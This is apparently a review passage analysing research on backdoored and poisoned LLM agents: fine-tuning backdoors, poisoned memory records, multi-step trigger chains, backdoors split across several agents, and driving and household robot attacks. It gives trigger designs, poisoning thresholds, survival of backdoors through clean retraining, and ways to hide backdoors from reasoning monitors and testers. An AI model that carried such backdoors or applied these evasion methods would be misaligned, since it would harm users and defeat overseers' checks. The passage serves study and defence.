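The query attack did more damage than the observation attack to the agent's other tasks. The researchers suggest this is because the query attack changes the agent's first thought, which may also affect how it handles unrelated requests, whereas the observation attack leaves first thoughts unchanged. To check, they trained comparison agents on fifty extra harmless shopping records. The agent with the query attack scored 11.8 per cent on operating-system tasks and 23.7 per cent on database tasks, against 15.7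 and 28.0 for its comparison agent. The agent with the observation attack scored 11.1 and 26.0, against 11.7 and 26.7. These figures fit the explanation, but the harmless records alone had raised the operating-system score from 11.1 to 15.7, so differences of a few points may be chance.

For the thought attack, Yang and colleagues used the base version of LLaMA2-7B and about 4,000 records of tool use, 80 of which were about translation. They varied the share of those 80 that used the attacker's tool from none to all, so these records made up at most about 2 per cent of the training data. The backdoored agents became more likely to call the attacker's tool and still completed about as many tasks as the clean agent.

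Each poisoned record in this experiment shows a legitimate tool producing a correct translation. The attacker changed only how often the tool appears, so someone checking the records one at a time would find nothing wrong. Reading the agent's written thoughts would not help much either. The tool's name appears in them, as the brand's name does in the shopping agent's thoughts, but neither choice looks suspicious by itself.

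### Operating systems, web pages and shops

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested more openly harmful behaviour in *BadAgent*. One of their agents manages files on a Linux computer. In their training example, a user asks how many files a directory contains, and the request includes the trigger. The agent downloads a program from an untrusted source, then gives the correct count. Another agent navigates websites and clicks an invisible button if a page contains one. The third shops online and buys a product that the attacker has listed.

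Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with between 6 and 13 billion weights using AdaLoRA and QLoRA, two efficient methods that adjust a small set of added weights and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Across three models, three tasks and both methods, the attack success rate was between 85 and 100 per cent. None of the agents showed the target behaviour without the trigger.

The evidence that the agents otherwise worked normally is weaker. Every score on clean web-navigation tasks is a multiple of one thirteenth, which suggests a very small test. One model scored 69.2 per cent after one kind of fine-tuning and 92.3 per cent after the other, a gap that could come from three answers.

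These attacks also used a lot of poisoned data. Wang and colleagues write that they poisoned half of the fine-tuning data, but a table comparing different shares lists the same results under "100%", so the true share may be higher. When the share was 20 per cent, the attack still succeeded 100 per cent of the time on all three tasks with QLoRA. With AdaLoRA, the success rate fell to 35 per cent on the operating-system task but stayed above 85 per cent on the other two. The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the fine-tuning method.

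Someone who read this agent's reasoning would catch the backdoor immediately, because in the training example, the thought before the download gives the trigger's presence as the reason for the action.

### Why clean training leaves the backdoor in place

Developers who download a model often fine-tune it again on trusted data. Wang and colleagues tested this as a defence on the operating-system and shopping agents, using clean records that did not overlap with the poisoned ones. The attack success rate stayed at or above 90 per cent in 12 combinations of model, task and choice of layers to retrain. Knowing which layers the attacker had changed made little difference.

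In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of this test on τ-bench, which simulates customer service with tools, and WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. In both, the target behaviour was a call that sends information about the user or the task to the attacker. They started with heavily poisoned agents (poisoning rates of 50 per cent for customer service and 25 per cent for the web) and trained them further on thousands of clean examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90 per cent in customer service and at 100 per cent on the web. Ordinary performance improved at first, so the developer would see the extra training working as intended.

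Reinforcement learning also failed to remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues took a backdoored customer-service agent based on Qwen-2.5-7B and rewarded it for completing 200 clean tasks. After three passes through the tasks, its success rate on ordinary work had risen from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, but the attack success rate had barely changed, from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent.

Training on clean data probably doesn't make the malicious action less likely when a trigger appears, because training changes a model's behaviour in the situations that the data contains, and clean data contains no triggers. Even if the trigger appeared during training, a reward for finishing the task wouldn't necessarily help, because an agent can leak a customer's details and still finish the task.

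### How few records are enough?

Boisvert and colleagues also looked for the smallest amount of poisoned data that works. For customer service, they mixed poisoned records into about 4,000 clean ones and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on the mixture. Forty poisoned records had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1 per cent, and 100 gave a rate of 97 per cent.

Because the rise is so steep, a trial run on part of a dataset could show no backdoor even though training on the full dataset would plant a working one. The exact threshold is unlikely to hold elsewhere. In the web experiments, with about 45,000 training examples, the backdoor first had some effect at 225 poisoned examples and reached 99.1 per cent at 454. That is more poisoned examples than in customer service but a smaller share of the data, 1 per cent against 2.5. The units also differ, since a web example is a single step and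 a customer-service example is a complete run.

Model size also matters. With 200 poisoned records, the version with 3 billion weights reached 47 per cent, while those with 7, 14 and 32 billion all reached 99.7 per cent. The smallest model was also the worst at ordinary customer service, so it may have learned less overall.

Some triggers are much harder to plant than others. Boisvert and colleagues compared a natural-sounding piece of hidden page text with a string of random identifiers of the same length. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the natural text worked 98.2 per cent of the time and the random string worked 8.4 per cent of the time. Raising the rate to 25 per cent brought the random string to 59 per cent, but the agent then became worse at its ordinary tasks. Looking for odd strings is therefore a less promising way to find backdoors, because in this experiment the trigger that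 blended in was also easier to plant.

The target behaviour also has to fit the task. When Boisvert and colleagues trained a web agent to leave for the attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time, but the agent completed only 5 per cent of its tasks. A user would notice that quickly, whereas an agent that leaks data can carry on with its work. They scored every attack by the call the agent made, so their success rates don't measure what its reasoning would have revealed to a reader.

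### Poisoning what a teacher reads

All of these attackers supply the training records or the model. Boisvert and colleagues also studied an attacker who can supply neither but controls a web page or tool used in collecting the records. Many developers collect training data by having a strong model, the teacher, work through tasks on live websites and tools, and then fine-tune a smaller student model on the records. The attacker can put a prompt injection in the page or tool. If the teacher follows it, the malicious action enters the records, and the student learns to imitate it.

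In customer service, 5 per cent of the student's training records were poisoned this way, and the student then obeyed the injection every time. On the web, 2.3 per cent of the records, or 1,242 examples, were poisoned, and the attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time. The web records had first passed through two other models, one that wrote a goal for each run and one that removed runs that didn't make sense.

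The trigger here is the text of the injection itself, so even an untrained student might follow it. Boisvert and colleagues found that it did so 17 per cent of the time in customer service and 41 per cent on the web. The attack therefore made an existing weakness much worse, which is a more modest result than planting a new behaviour. It is still valuable to an attacker, because an injection that used to fail more often than not now nearly always works.

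### A chain of triggers

The backdoors described so far need only one trigger, but *Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes one that needs several in the right order. The attacker wants an agent shopping in WebShop to buy the most expensive item. The first trigger is a rare word in the user's request. It makes the agent take a malicious step to a page that contains the second trigger, and the next step leads to the third. The attacker finds the later triggers by exploring the shop beforehand and noting distinctive text along the route.

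At each step $t$, the agent takes the $k$-th malicious action only if

$$C_k(t)\;\equiv\;(tr_k\in o_t)\;\wedge\;\big(\{tr_1,\dots,tr_{k-1}\}=\mathbb{T}_{\text{seen}}\big)$$

The first part means that the current observation contains trigger $k$, and the second means that the agent has already seen and acted on all the earlier triggers. If a trigger is missing or out of order, the agent goes back a step and returns to the user's task.

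Qiu and colleagues' training data contains four kinds of example. From most to least common, they are ordinary steps, complete chains, interrupted chains, and chains in the wrong order. Their attacker runs the whole training process, so it has no reason to keep the poisoning rate low.

The experiments covered four text models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The success rate at each step of the chain was between 95 and 100 per cent. Incomplete chains set off the malicious action in at most 4 per cent of cases, and for most models never, so a tester who happened on only one of the triggers would rarely see it. For a fifth model, which works from images, one table gives a success rate of 100 per cent at the third step and another gives 75, so the evidence that the method works with images is weaker.

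Qiu and colleagues tested each original model, a copy fine-tuned on clean records, and a copy with the backdoor, both in an ordinary shop and in a faulty one whose first page came back empty. The result from the ordinary shop is more surprising. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are listed in the order original, clean fine-tuning, backdoor.

| Model | Normal shop | First page empty |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 0.38 / 0.56 / 0.68 | 0.00 / 0.59 / 0.61 |
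| AgentEvol-7B | 0.80 / 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.00 / 0.55 / 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 / 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.01 / 0.18 / 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.22 / 0.10 |

AgentLM and AgentEvol were already trained to shop in WebShop, and their backdoored copies did at least as well as the clean ones in every test. The backdoored copies of the two general-purpose models never did better than the clean ones and usually did worse.

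Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the broken chains in the training data, which teach the agent to go back when a page isn't what it expected. Going back is also the right response to an empty page. If this plausible explanation is right, the malicious examples may contribute nothing to the improvement. An agent trained on clean records plus harmless examples of going back might do just as well, but the comparison doesn't include one. Whatever the cause, a developer comparing the models on robustness would have seen the backdoored AgentEvol score far higher than the clean one. As in *Malice in Agentland*, the measures count only actions, so they don't show whether the agent's thoughts revealed the backdoor.

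### Coding agents that reason before they act

The models in these experiments are older or simpler than the ones that now write software. *Kerkoporta* tested Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion weights, which write out their reasoning before each action and work through long coding tasks. Syros and colleagues put the trigger in the result of a tool call, such as a file search, and the model then responds with a malicious tool call. The three target behaviours were deleting the user's working files, copying the user's commands to the attacker, and opening the computer to remote control.

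This took far more poisoned data than backdooring the customer-service agents did. Syros and colleagues started with about 2,400 solved coding tasks and added poisoned records equal to 25 or 50 per cent of that number. They paired each poisoned record with a harmless twin that lacked the trigger, to teach the model that only the trigger should set off the behaviour. At the higher rate, there were about 1,200 poisoned records, which made up a quarter of the final mixture.

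Both rates worked on tasks like those in training, with success between 86 and 100 per cent. In five software projects that the models had not trained on, success averaged between 33 and 63 per cent at the lower rate, depending on the model and the target behaviour, and between 84 and 95 per cent at the higher rate. The results from familiar tasks would have badly overstated what the weaker attack could do to a real victim. The customer-service threshold of 100 records comes from a test on new tasks in the same simulated shop, so an attacker might need more records to make that backdoor work elsewhere.

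The backdoor's success also depended on the harness. Syros and colleagues had recorded the poisoned runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the smaller model's backdoor worked 97 per cent of the time. It worked 74 per cent of the time in Pi, an open-source harness, and 37 per cent in OpenAI's Codex, which expects shell commands in a different form. The larger model's rates were 91, 77 and 63 per cent, respectively.

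An attacker can also deliberately restrict a backdoor to one harness. Syros and colleagues trained models to respond to the trigger only if the harness offers a particular tool. With the tool present, the attack worked 63 per cent of the time on the smaller model and 95 per cent on the larger one. It never worked when they removed the tool or switched to the Pi harness. A developer who tested the model without that tool could therefore use the exact trigger and still not activate the backdoor.

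The poisoning made the models worse at coding, and a short round of reinforcement learning was meant to repair the damage. The smaller model's average score on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 31.0 to 24.1 per cent after the poisoning and rose to 35.6 after the repair, while the backdoor stayed intact. The larger model recovered less than the paper's summary suggests. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, fell from 54.3 to 47.4 per cent and was still 47.3 after the repair. Excluding runs that hit the time limit nearly closes the gap, but a user would also notice an agent that takes too long.

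### Does the reasoning give it away?

The poisoned records in *Kerkoporta* include a line of reasoning that mentions the trigger and says the model will make the malicious call, and a line after the call that says it has been made. Syros and colleagues also tested leaving these lines out, using the higher poisoning rate and the behaviour that copies the user's commands.

| Model | Tasks | With the lines | Without |
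|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | Familiar | 85.9% | 1.6% |
| 4 billion weights | Unfamiliar | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| 9 billion weights | Familiar | 93.8% | 60.9% |
| 9 billion weights | Unfamiliar | 84.1% | 0.0% |

Without the lines, the backdoor almost disappeared on unfamiliar projects. A language model's written reasoning affects the words it generates next, so the model probably learns one short link from the trigger to the written acknowledgement and another from the acknowledgement to the call. Without that sentence, it has to connect a word somewhere in a long file directly to a complicated command, and it seems to rely on other features of the training tasks instead.

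A monitor that read this reasoning could catch the agent before the harness ran the call, but this defence may not keep working. The larger model kept a success rate of 61 per cent on familiar tasks without the telltale lines, and Syros and colleagues suggest that still larger models may not need them. They also cite work by Severi and colleagues, who trained a model in gradual stages to produce the attacker's output while its written reasoning looked harmless. Syros and colleagues think the same approach might work on coding agents, but they did not test it.

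## Can a trigger planted in memory or in one agent spread to later decisions?

The attackers described so far had to put a backdoor into a model's weights. An agent with unmodified weights can also have a backdoor, because it keeps rereading what it wrote and looked up earlier.

A bad input to a model that answers a single question spoils only that answer, but an agent carries the results of each step into the next. *BackdoorAgent* writes this as

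$$x_{t+1}=x_t\cup\{p_t,\,m_t,\,o_t\}$$

where $x_t$ is everything the model can see at step $t$, $p_t$ is its latest plan, $m_t$ is what it has retrieved from memory, and $o_t$ is what its tools have returned. The rule only adds material, so a false statement from a web page stays in view and may become part of the model's own plan, where it no longer looks like something a stranger wrote. If the agent saves the statement to long-term memory, it can also affect tasks that begin weeks later.

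### A record that only the trigger retrieves

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) planted backdoors in the memories of three agents without changing their models. These agents store each past task as a request paired with the solution that worked. When a new request arrives, a small neural network turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The agent retrieves the stored requests with the closest embeddings and gives them, along with their solutions, to the language model as examples to follow.

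One of the three agents manages hospital records. To attack it, someone adds a trigger of about two words to an ordinary request and stores it, with a "solution" that deletes patient information, among about 700 genuine records. Requests without the trigger are closer to the genuine records, so the agent handles them normally. When a request contains the trigger, the agent retrieves the planted record, and the model treats it as an example of how the agent handled such a request before. The model then generates a similar command, and the harness runs it.

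The hard part is the retrieval. A trigger chosen by hand might barely change the embedding, and the request would still bring up genuine records. Chen and colleagues therefore search for a trigger $x$ that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\big\lVert E(q\oplus x)-c_n\big\rVert\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\big\lVert E(q\oplus x)-\bar E(x)\big\rVert$$

$E(q\oplus x)$ is the embedding of request $q$ with the trigger inserted, $Q$ is a sample of requests, the $c_n$ are the centres of the $N$ clusters that ordinary requests form, and $\bar E(x)$ is the average embedding of the triggered requests. The first term pushes triggered requests away from ordinary ones, the second pulls them together, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The trigger then moves a request, whatever else it contains, to a region where the only stored records are the attacker's.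 Two further conditions keep the trigger readable and make the model likely to copy the planted example. In the driving agent, 80 per cent of triggered requests retrieved only planted records. This share fell to 57 per cent without the first term and to 63 per cent without the second.

The table averages results over two language models (GPT-3.5 and Llama 3) and two kinds of retrieval network. The fifth column covers only cases in which every retrieved record was planted.

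| Agent's task | Stored records | Planted | Only planted records retrieved | Target action, after such a retrieval | Final harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
| Answering questions | 10,000 | 4 | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% |
| Hospital records | 700 | 2 | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% |

The paper's summary gives an average attack success rate above 80 per cent, but this is true only of retrieval. The average for final harm, such as a collision, is 62.6 per cent. The summary also gives a poisoning rate below 0.1 per cent, but two poisoned records in 700 is nearly 0.3 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point on average.

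The figures for final harm are hard to interpret. With Llama 3, the hospital agent took the target action in only 8 to 22 per cent of the cases where it had retrieved nothing but planted records, yet the harm occurred in 66 to 69 per cent of tests, so most of it must have come about in some other way. Some of the harm may be ordinary failure, because this version of the agent completed only about a third of its ordinary tasks. The comparison includes no harm rate for unattacked agents.

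Both language models are out of date, but the method does not depend on them. Chen and colleagues found that a trigger designed for one retrieval network often worked on others, including one from OpenAI that they could access only through its public interface.

### How a record gets into memory

AgentPoison's attacker can write to the agent's database, perhaps because an outside company hosts it or because it draws on pages that anyone can edit. Later attacks need less access. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the attacker only sends requests and reads the replies, like any user, and the agent itself saves the harmful records. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes an attacker who never talks to the agent. Instead, a document, web page or code repository leads the assistant to store an invented fact about its user. That fact can lie dormant and reappear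 in several later conversations.

*MemPoison* (Gao et al., 2026) found that checking each record before an agent saves it lets through records that look harmless at that point. Some do damage only when the agent retrieves them together, and a filter that checks one record at a time cannot account for those combinations. Others do damage only when a trigger appears.

### Planning, memory and tools compared

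BackdoorAgent runs seven published attacks in the same software and sorts them by the stage they corrupt. A planning attack alters the agent's plan, a memory attack alters what it retrieves, and a tool attack alters what its tools return. The software corrupts one stage, leaves the other two clean, and logs every step. BackdoorAgent also uses this setup to test whether the probabilities of an agent's words reveal an attack.

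The attacker tries to make the question-answering agent give a particular wrong answer, the coding agent do something destructive such as deleting a database, the web agent buy the wrong item, and the driving agent do something unsafe such as stopping suddenly.

The paper's summary reports "trigger persistence" of 43.58 per cent for planning attacks, 77.97 per cent for memory attacks and 60.28 per cent for tool attacks on agents based on GPT models. The detailed results give the same numbers as average attack success rates. They show the average share of runs in which the target behaviour occurred and don't measure how long a trigger stayed active or how many steps it affected.

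The averages cover two models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, on three of the four tasks. Adding GPT-4o mini's results on the web task would lower them to about 37, 68 and 52 per cent. The tool figure also combines two attacks with success rates of about 88 and 33 per cent.

The experiment did not retrain these closed models, so the figures measure how clean models respond to planted context and provide little evidence about backdoors in weights. BadAgent, which normally depends on poisoned fine-tuning, appears only in the results for open models, where it succeeded in 7 to 27 per cent of runs. In its inventors' tests, it succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time. The models and tasks were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that BackdoorAgent used the trigger without the fine-tuning that normally makes it work.

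Results also vary greatly between models and tasks. These are the attack success rates for AgentPoison's method on four closed models:

| Model | Coding | Questions | Driving | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5% | 28.5% | 39.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.5% | 37.9% | 48.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.0% | 48.9% | 92.7% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.4% | 57.3% | 95.2% | – |

No model in the table is safe in every setting. Claude completely resisted one attack on the web but failed in most coding runs. A different attack, which works through the plan, succeeded against Claude 97 per cent of the time on the web and 1 per cent in coding. A developer who tested one task with one attack could therefore conclude that a model is safe or that it is vulnerable, depending on which they chose.

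A successful attack sometimes leaves ordinary performance nearly intact. Qwen2.5-72B showed the target behaviour in 88 per cent of attacked coding runs and still passed 75.9 per cent of its tasks, compared with 78.5 per cent without an attack. The same attack, however, cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on questions from 77.6 to 44.5 per cent. The paper describes Kimi K2's accuracy on questions as rising slightly under attack, but its own table shows a fall from 71.3 to 56.4 per cent.

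### Following a poisoned note through later sessions

An attack through memory succeeds only if the agent saves the poisoned text, retrieves it at the right time and acts on it. An attack success rate combines these steps, but *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured them separately. In its example, an email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference may leak every invoice from then on.

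Memory changes at the end of each session, and the agent reads from it at the start of the next:

$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t),\qquad c_{t+1}=\rho(M_t,x_{t+1})$$

$M_t$ is the memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ is the trajectory of that session, $x_{t+1}$ is the next request and $c_{t+1}$ is what the agent retrieves for it. The rules for writing to memory, $U$, and for retrieving from it, $\rho$, differ between memory systems. The attacker only adds text to one tool result in one session. The text contains no secret trigger, but it takes effect when a suitable task comes up.

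The researchers tested five memory systems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table leaves out the session in which the agent first read the poisoned text.

| Memory system | Text saved | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on, once retrieved | Acted on, all later tasks | Runs with at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
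| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

Four of the systems saved the text almost every time, so the differences between them arise mainly at retrieval. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session, but its search returns short facts about how things are related. In one banking run the researchers examined, the saved record contained the whole instruction, but the retrieved facts omitted it. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts before saving anything, which may be why it often failed to save the instruction.

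These rates come from a fixed text that was not tailored to the memory system. When another model rewrote the text to suit each system, the share of later tasks affected rose from 15 to 46 per cent in Letta and from 21 to 44 per cent in A-MEM, but only from 7.8 to 9.3 per cent in Graphiti. The choice of memory system can therefore limit an attack considerably, even when the attacker knows which system the agent uses.

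A poisoned note can also lead to new ones. MemoryDojo removes retrieved notes from each session's log before the memory system saves it, so the system does not simply save old notes again. But an agent that obeys a poisoned note leaves its own words and actions in the log, and the memory system saves those. Some systems also rewrite older, harmless notes to reflect new ones. In A-MEM, among the later sessions that retrieved any poison, 40 per cent retrieved at least one note derived from the original. With the rewritten text, the share was 63 per cent. Deleting the original would not have removed the derived notes, and the researchers suggest that several matching notes may make an instruction look like established practice.

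Having harmless conversations already in memory gives some protection. When the agents had stored about 50 of them and then worked on mixed tasks, they acted on the poison in at most about 5 per cent of later tasks, and in none with Letta. Tests that start with an empty memory therefore probably overstate the risk to any one task. But the risk accumulates over a long run, and 45 per cent of the runs with Memora still contained at least one attack.

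### Attacks that appear only late in a run

A poisoned note in an agent's memory may have no visible effect for a long time. A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied this delay in 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The Regina researcher's article in The Conversation lists four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could escape tests that judged one step at a time, and became apparent only in later interactions.

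The article's example is a false entry in an employee's notebook that lists a certain person's requests as already approved. The entry has no effect until that person requests something. A security team that tested an agent just after it saved such a note would see normal behaviour and might judge the agent safe.

In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before the attack succeeded. A monitor that lowered its alert level whenever behaviour improved could miss those attacks. The article gives no rates, so it shows that late effects occur in simulation but not how common they are. In MemoryDojo, agents using Letta acted on the poison in about 15 per cent of mixed tasks without the earlier conversations, and the rate was no lower when more than 30 sessions had passed since the agent read it.

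### A backdoor divided among several agents

Some systems divide a job among several agents, with a manager that assigns the parts and combines the results. In *Collaborative Shadows*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how an attacker can divide a backdoor in the same way. The attacker tampers with several of the agents' tools. Each tool still does its job, but the first time an agent calls it, the tool adds one encrypted piece of a program to its result. The agent can't read the piece and carries on, and the piece stays in its memory.

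One of the pieces also collects private data that an agent passes to the tool. After the job ends, software outside the agents searches all their memories, decrypts the pieces, puts them in order and runs the program. No agent holds the whole program, and the attack fails if any piece is missing.

The attack succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of runs on two sets of tasks, with little effect on the agents' ordinary work. On a third, harder set, it succeeded in 51 to 77 per cent of runs, because the agents often got stuck before reaching the step the attacker needed. The attack almost never succeeded unless the attacker also wrote part of the user's request, telling a particular agent to use a particular tool.

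The attacker therefore needs control of several tools, the request, and a program that can read every agent's memory afterwards. Someone with that much access could probably steal the data more simply, since one of the corrupted tools already receives it. Splitting the attack into pieces does, however, hide it from any check that looks at only one step or one agent. The attack is also weak evidence that corrupted decisions spread between agents, because the agents only carry the pieces and the malicious program runs outside them.

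The attack was less reliable when Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it for *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, to study how soon a monitor could notice it. Of the 981 runs in which a tool released at least one piece, the program was assembled and ran in 43.6 per cent. The rate ranged from 14.5 to 72.1 per cent depending on the model, and it also varied with the tools. Qwen3 4B assembled the program in 84 per cent of runs with weather, news and geography tools but in 19 per cent with a staff database. All the models were small enough to run on local machines, which may explain part of the difference from the original results.

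A harmful instruction could also spread through the messages agents exchange. Matsuoka points out that an agent that can only draft text might do no damage itself but still pass the instruction to one that holds passwords. In his example with two groups of agents, an affected agent passes the instruction to fewer than one other agent in its own group on average, so the instruction would die out in either group alone. Messages between the groups raise the overall growth factor to 1.092 per round, enough for the instruction to keep spreading at first. Isolating the agents and restricting what they can store lowers the factor to 0.381. Matsuoka made up these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate how likely such an outbreak is.

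## What happens when language models plan for cars and household robots?

A language model can also plan for a moving machine, such as a car. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (2024), by Jiao, Xie and colleagues, attacks driving systems in which sensors and other software produce a written description of the scene. The model reads this description along with the car's speed and navigation instructions, writes out its reasoning and chooses a manoeuvre, such as changing lane, speeding up or slowing down. A controller carries out the manoeuvre, and the process repeats with the new scene. Some of these systems also retrieve records of similar situations and add them to the model's input.

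General-purpose models are bad at this kind of planning. On a simple lane-choice task, GPT-3.5 was right 69 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 100 per cent afterwards. Developers therefore have a good reason to download a model that someone else has fine-tuned for driving, and the attacker here is the person who publishes that model.

### Three ways to set off the backdoor

Jiao and colleagues call their set of attacks BALD. In the simplest one, the trigger is a rare phrase in the prompt. One poisoned example describes a car that would have 1.2 seconds before a collision in the left lane and 4.2 seconds in the right. The correct choice is the right lane, which gives the car more time, but the poisoned reasoning includes an invented rule connected with the phrase, reverses the comparison and leads to the left lane. To use this backdoor, the attacker has to break into the car's software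 while it is running and insert the phrase. Someone with that much access could probably falsify the scene description or the command directly, so the phrase is more useful as a component of other attacks.

The second attack uses a physical scene as the trigger. When a grey rubbish bin stands in the road ahead, the model accelerates. To trigger it, the attacker only has to put a bin in the road and needs no access to the software.

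The third attack hides the trigger phrase in the records that the system retrieves. The attacker writes a record that contains the phrase along with correct facts and sound advice about a particular scene. When the car meets a similar scene, the system retrieves the record, and the phrase enters the prompt and activates the backdoor in the model's weights. The attacker must be able to add records to the database and test searches on it, but doesn't have to alter the prompt while the car is driving. Unlike the harmful example that AgentPoison gives an unmodified model to copy, this record is harmless by itself, so checking the database for false entries wouldn't reveal it. The attacker can also target a new scene later by adding another record, without retraining the model.

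### Scenes that must not set it off

A scene is a less precise trigger than a phrase. When Jiao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the bin scenes in the most direct way, it accelerated in 94 per cent of scenes with a grey bin and in 96 per cent of scenes that differed from those in one or two details. The model seems to have learned to speed up at almost any object in the road.

The remedy is to add boundary samples, which are copies of the trigger scene with a small change, such as a blue bin or a grey mailbox, paired with the correct decision to slow down. Boundary samples alone made the model too cautious. False activations fell to 10 per cent, but the attack success rate also fell, to 18 per cent.

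Jiao and colleagues then had the model begin its reasoning in both kinds of example by writing down what is in the road and whether it satisfies an invented law about grey bins. If it does, the model reasons its way to accelerating. Otherwise, it reasons normally. Adding this test brought the success rate back up to 78 per cent and kept false activations at 12 per cent.

It also makes the backdoor easy to spot in the model's written reasoning. In one training example, a car moving at 6 miles an hour accelerates towards the bin to keep traffic flowing. A reader might mistake the acceleration for poor judgement, but not the invented law that comes before it in the reasoning.

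### Results on three older models

The experiments used GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2. HighwayEnv is a simple motorway simulator, and nuScenes is a collection of recorded city driving. Each cell shows two percentages, the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean scenes. For scene triggers, a third percentage shows the rate of false activations on boundary scenes.

| Test | Trigger | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2 | PaLM2 |
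|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighwayEnv | Phrase | 100 / 99.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96.8 |
| HighwayEnv | Scene | 95.1 / 78.0 / 13.1 | 74.2 / 93.5 / 22.6 | 100 / 80.6 / 42.0 |
| HighwayEnv | Retrieved record | 100 / 100 | 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 98.4 |
| nuScenes | Phrase | 100 / 74 | 100 / 74 | 100 / 72 |
| nuScenes | Scene | 78 / 64 / 12 | 86 / 66 / 16 | 36 / 70 / 2 |
| nuScenes | Retrieved record | 35.5 / 66 | 35.5 / 80 | 35.5 / 72 |

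The paper's summary gives success rates for scene triggers of above 65 per cent and up to 90, but the rates in its table range from 36 to 100 per cent. PaLM2 produced both the lowest and highest rates. In HighwayEnv, the trigger always activated its backdoor, but the backdoor also misfired on 42 per cent of boundary scenes. On nuScenes, the backdoor rarely misfired but usually failed to activate when the trigger was present.

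Scene triggers can also impair ordinary driving. In HighwayEnv, GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on clean data chose the correct lane every time, while the version with the scene backdoor did so 78 per cent of the time. Jiao and colleagues point out that this still beats the original model, but a developer comparing several fine-tuned models would have little reason to pick it.

The retrieved-record attack has the same success rate on nuScenes for all three models because the same search system chose their records. The rate matches 11 scenes out of 31, and the attack succeeded whenever the system found a poisoned record. A grey bin was too general a description to retrieve the right record reliably. Retrieval worked much better in HighwayEnv, where the attackers described one make and colour of car with its hazard lights on. The nuScenes database also held only three poisoned records and 25 clean ones,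 so these figures are weak evidence about retrieval from a large database.

The nuScenes tests are open-loop, meaning the model makes a decision about a recorded moment and that decision has no effect on what follows. In a closed-loop test, each action changes what the system observes next. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a closed-loop benchmark, Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA driving simulator and scores whole journeys. HighwayEnv can also run in a closed loop, but the figures in the table count lane choices rather than crashes.

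In the nuScenes tests, Jiao and colleagues had a language model write the grey bin into descriptions of recorded scenes, so no camera had to detect it. For the CARLA training images, they told GPT-4 to mention a bin if it couldn't see one. The results therefore show that a model reacts to the words "grey bin" in a description, but not whether a real car's cameras and software would produce those words.

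### A knife on the bed, and some defences

The household tests used VirtualHome, a simulator in which the model writes a short program and a simulated person carries it out. In one run, a user asks the agent to wash the dishes. The agent goes to the kitchen as planned, then fetches a knife and puts it on a bed. The attack succeeded every time when the trigger was the phrase or the retrieved record, and 85 per cent of the time when it was a scene.

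In this case, any plan that involved the kitchen triggered the backdoor. Six of the ten standard tasks involved the kitchen, so Jiao and colleagues had to create other tasks to measure clean performance. A household would probably discover such a backdoor on the first day.

Defences worked unevenly. Deleting the ten most unusual words from each prompt cut the trigger phrase's success rate on nuScenes from 100 to 24 per cent, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 74 to 64 per cent and made each decision take almost eight times as long. This defence had almost no effect on the scene trigger, which contains no unusual words. Against poisoned records, adding two clean examples to the prompt was usually enough to protect PaLM2, but the attack on GPT-3.5 still succeeded nearly every time with ten.

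Further training on clean data reduced the trigger phrase's success rate in HighwayEnv from 100 to 58 per cent. This was a larger drop than the same treatment achieved with the web and customer-service agents in *Malice in Agentland*, but 58 per cent is still too high for a car. Training on triggered prompts with correct answers removed the backdoor completely, but a defender can do that only after discovering the trigger. None of these defences involved reading the model's reasoning, where the invented law would have been obvious.

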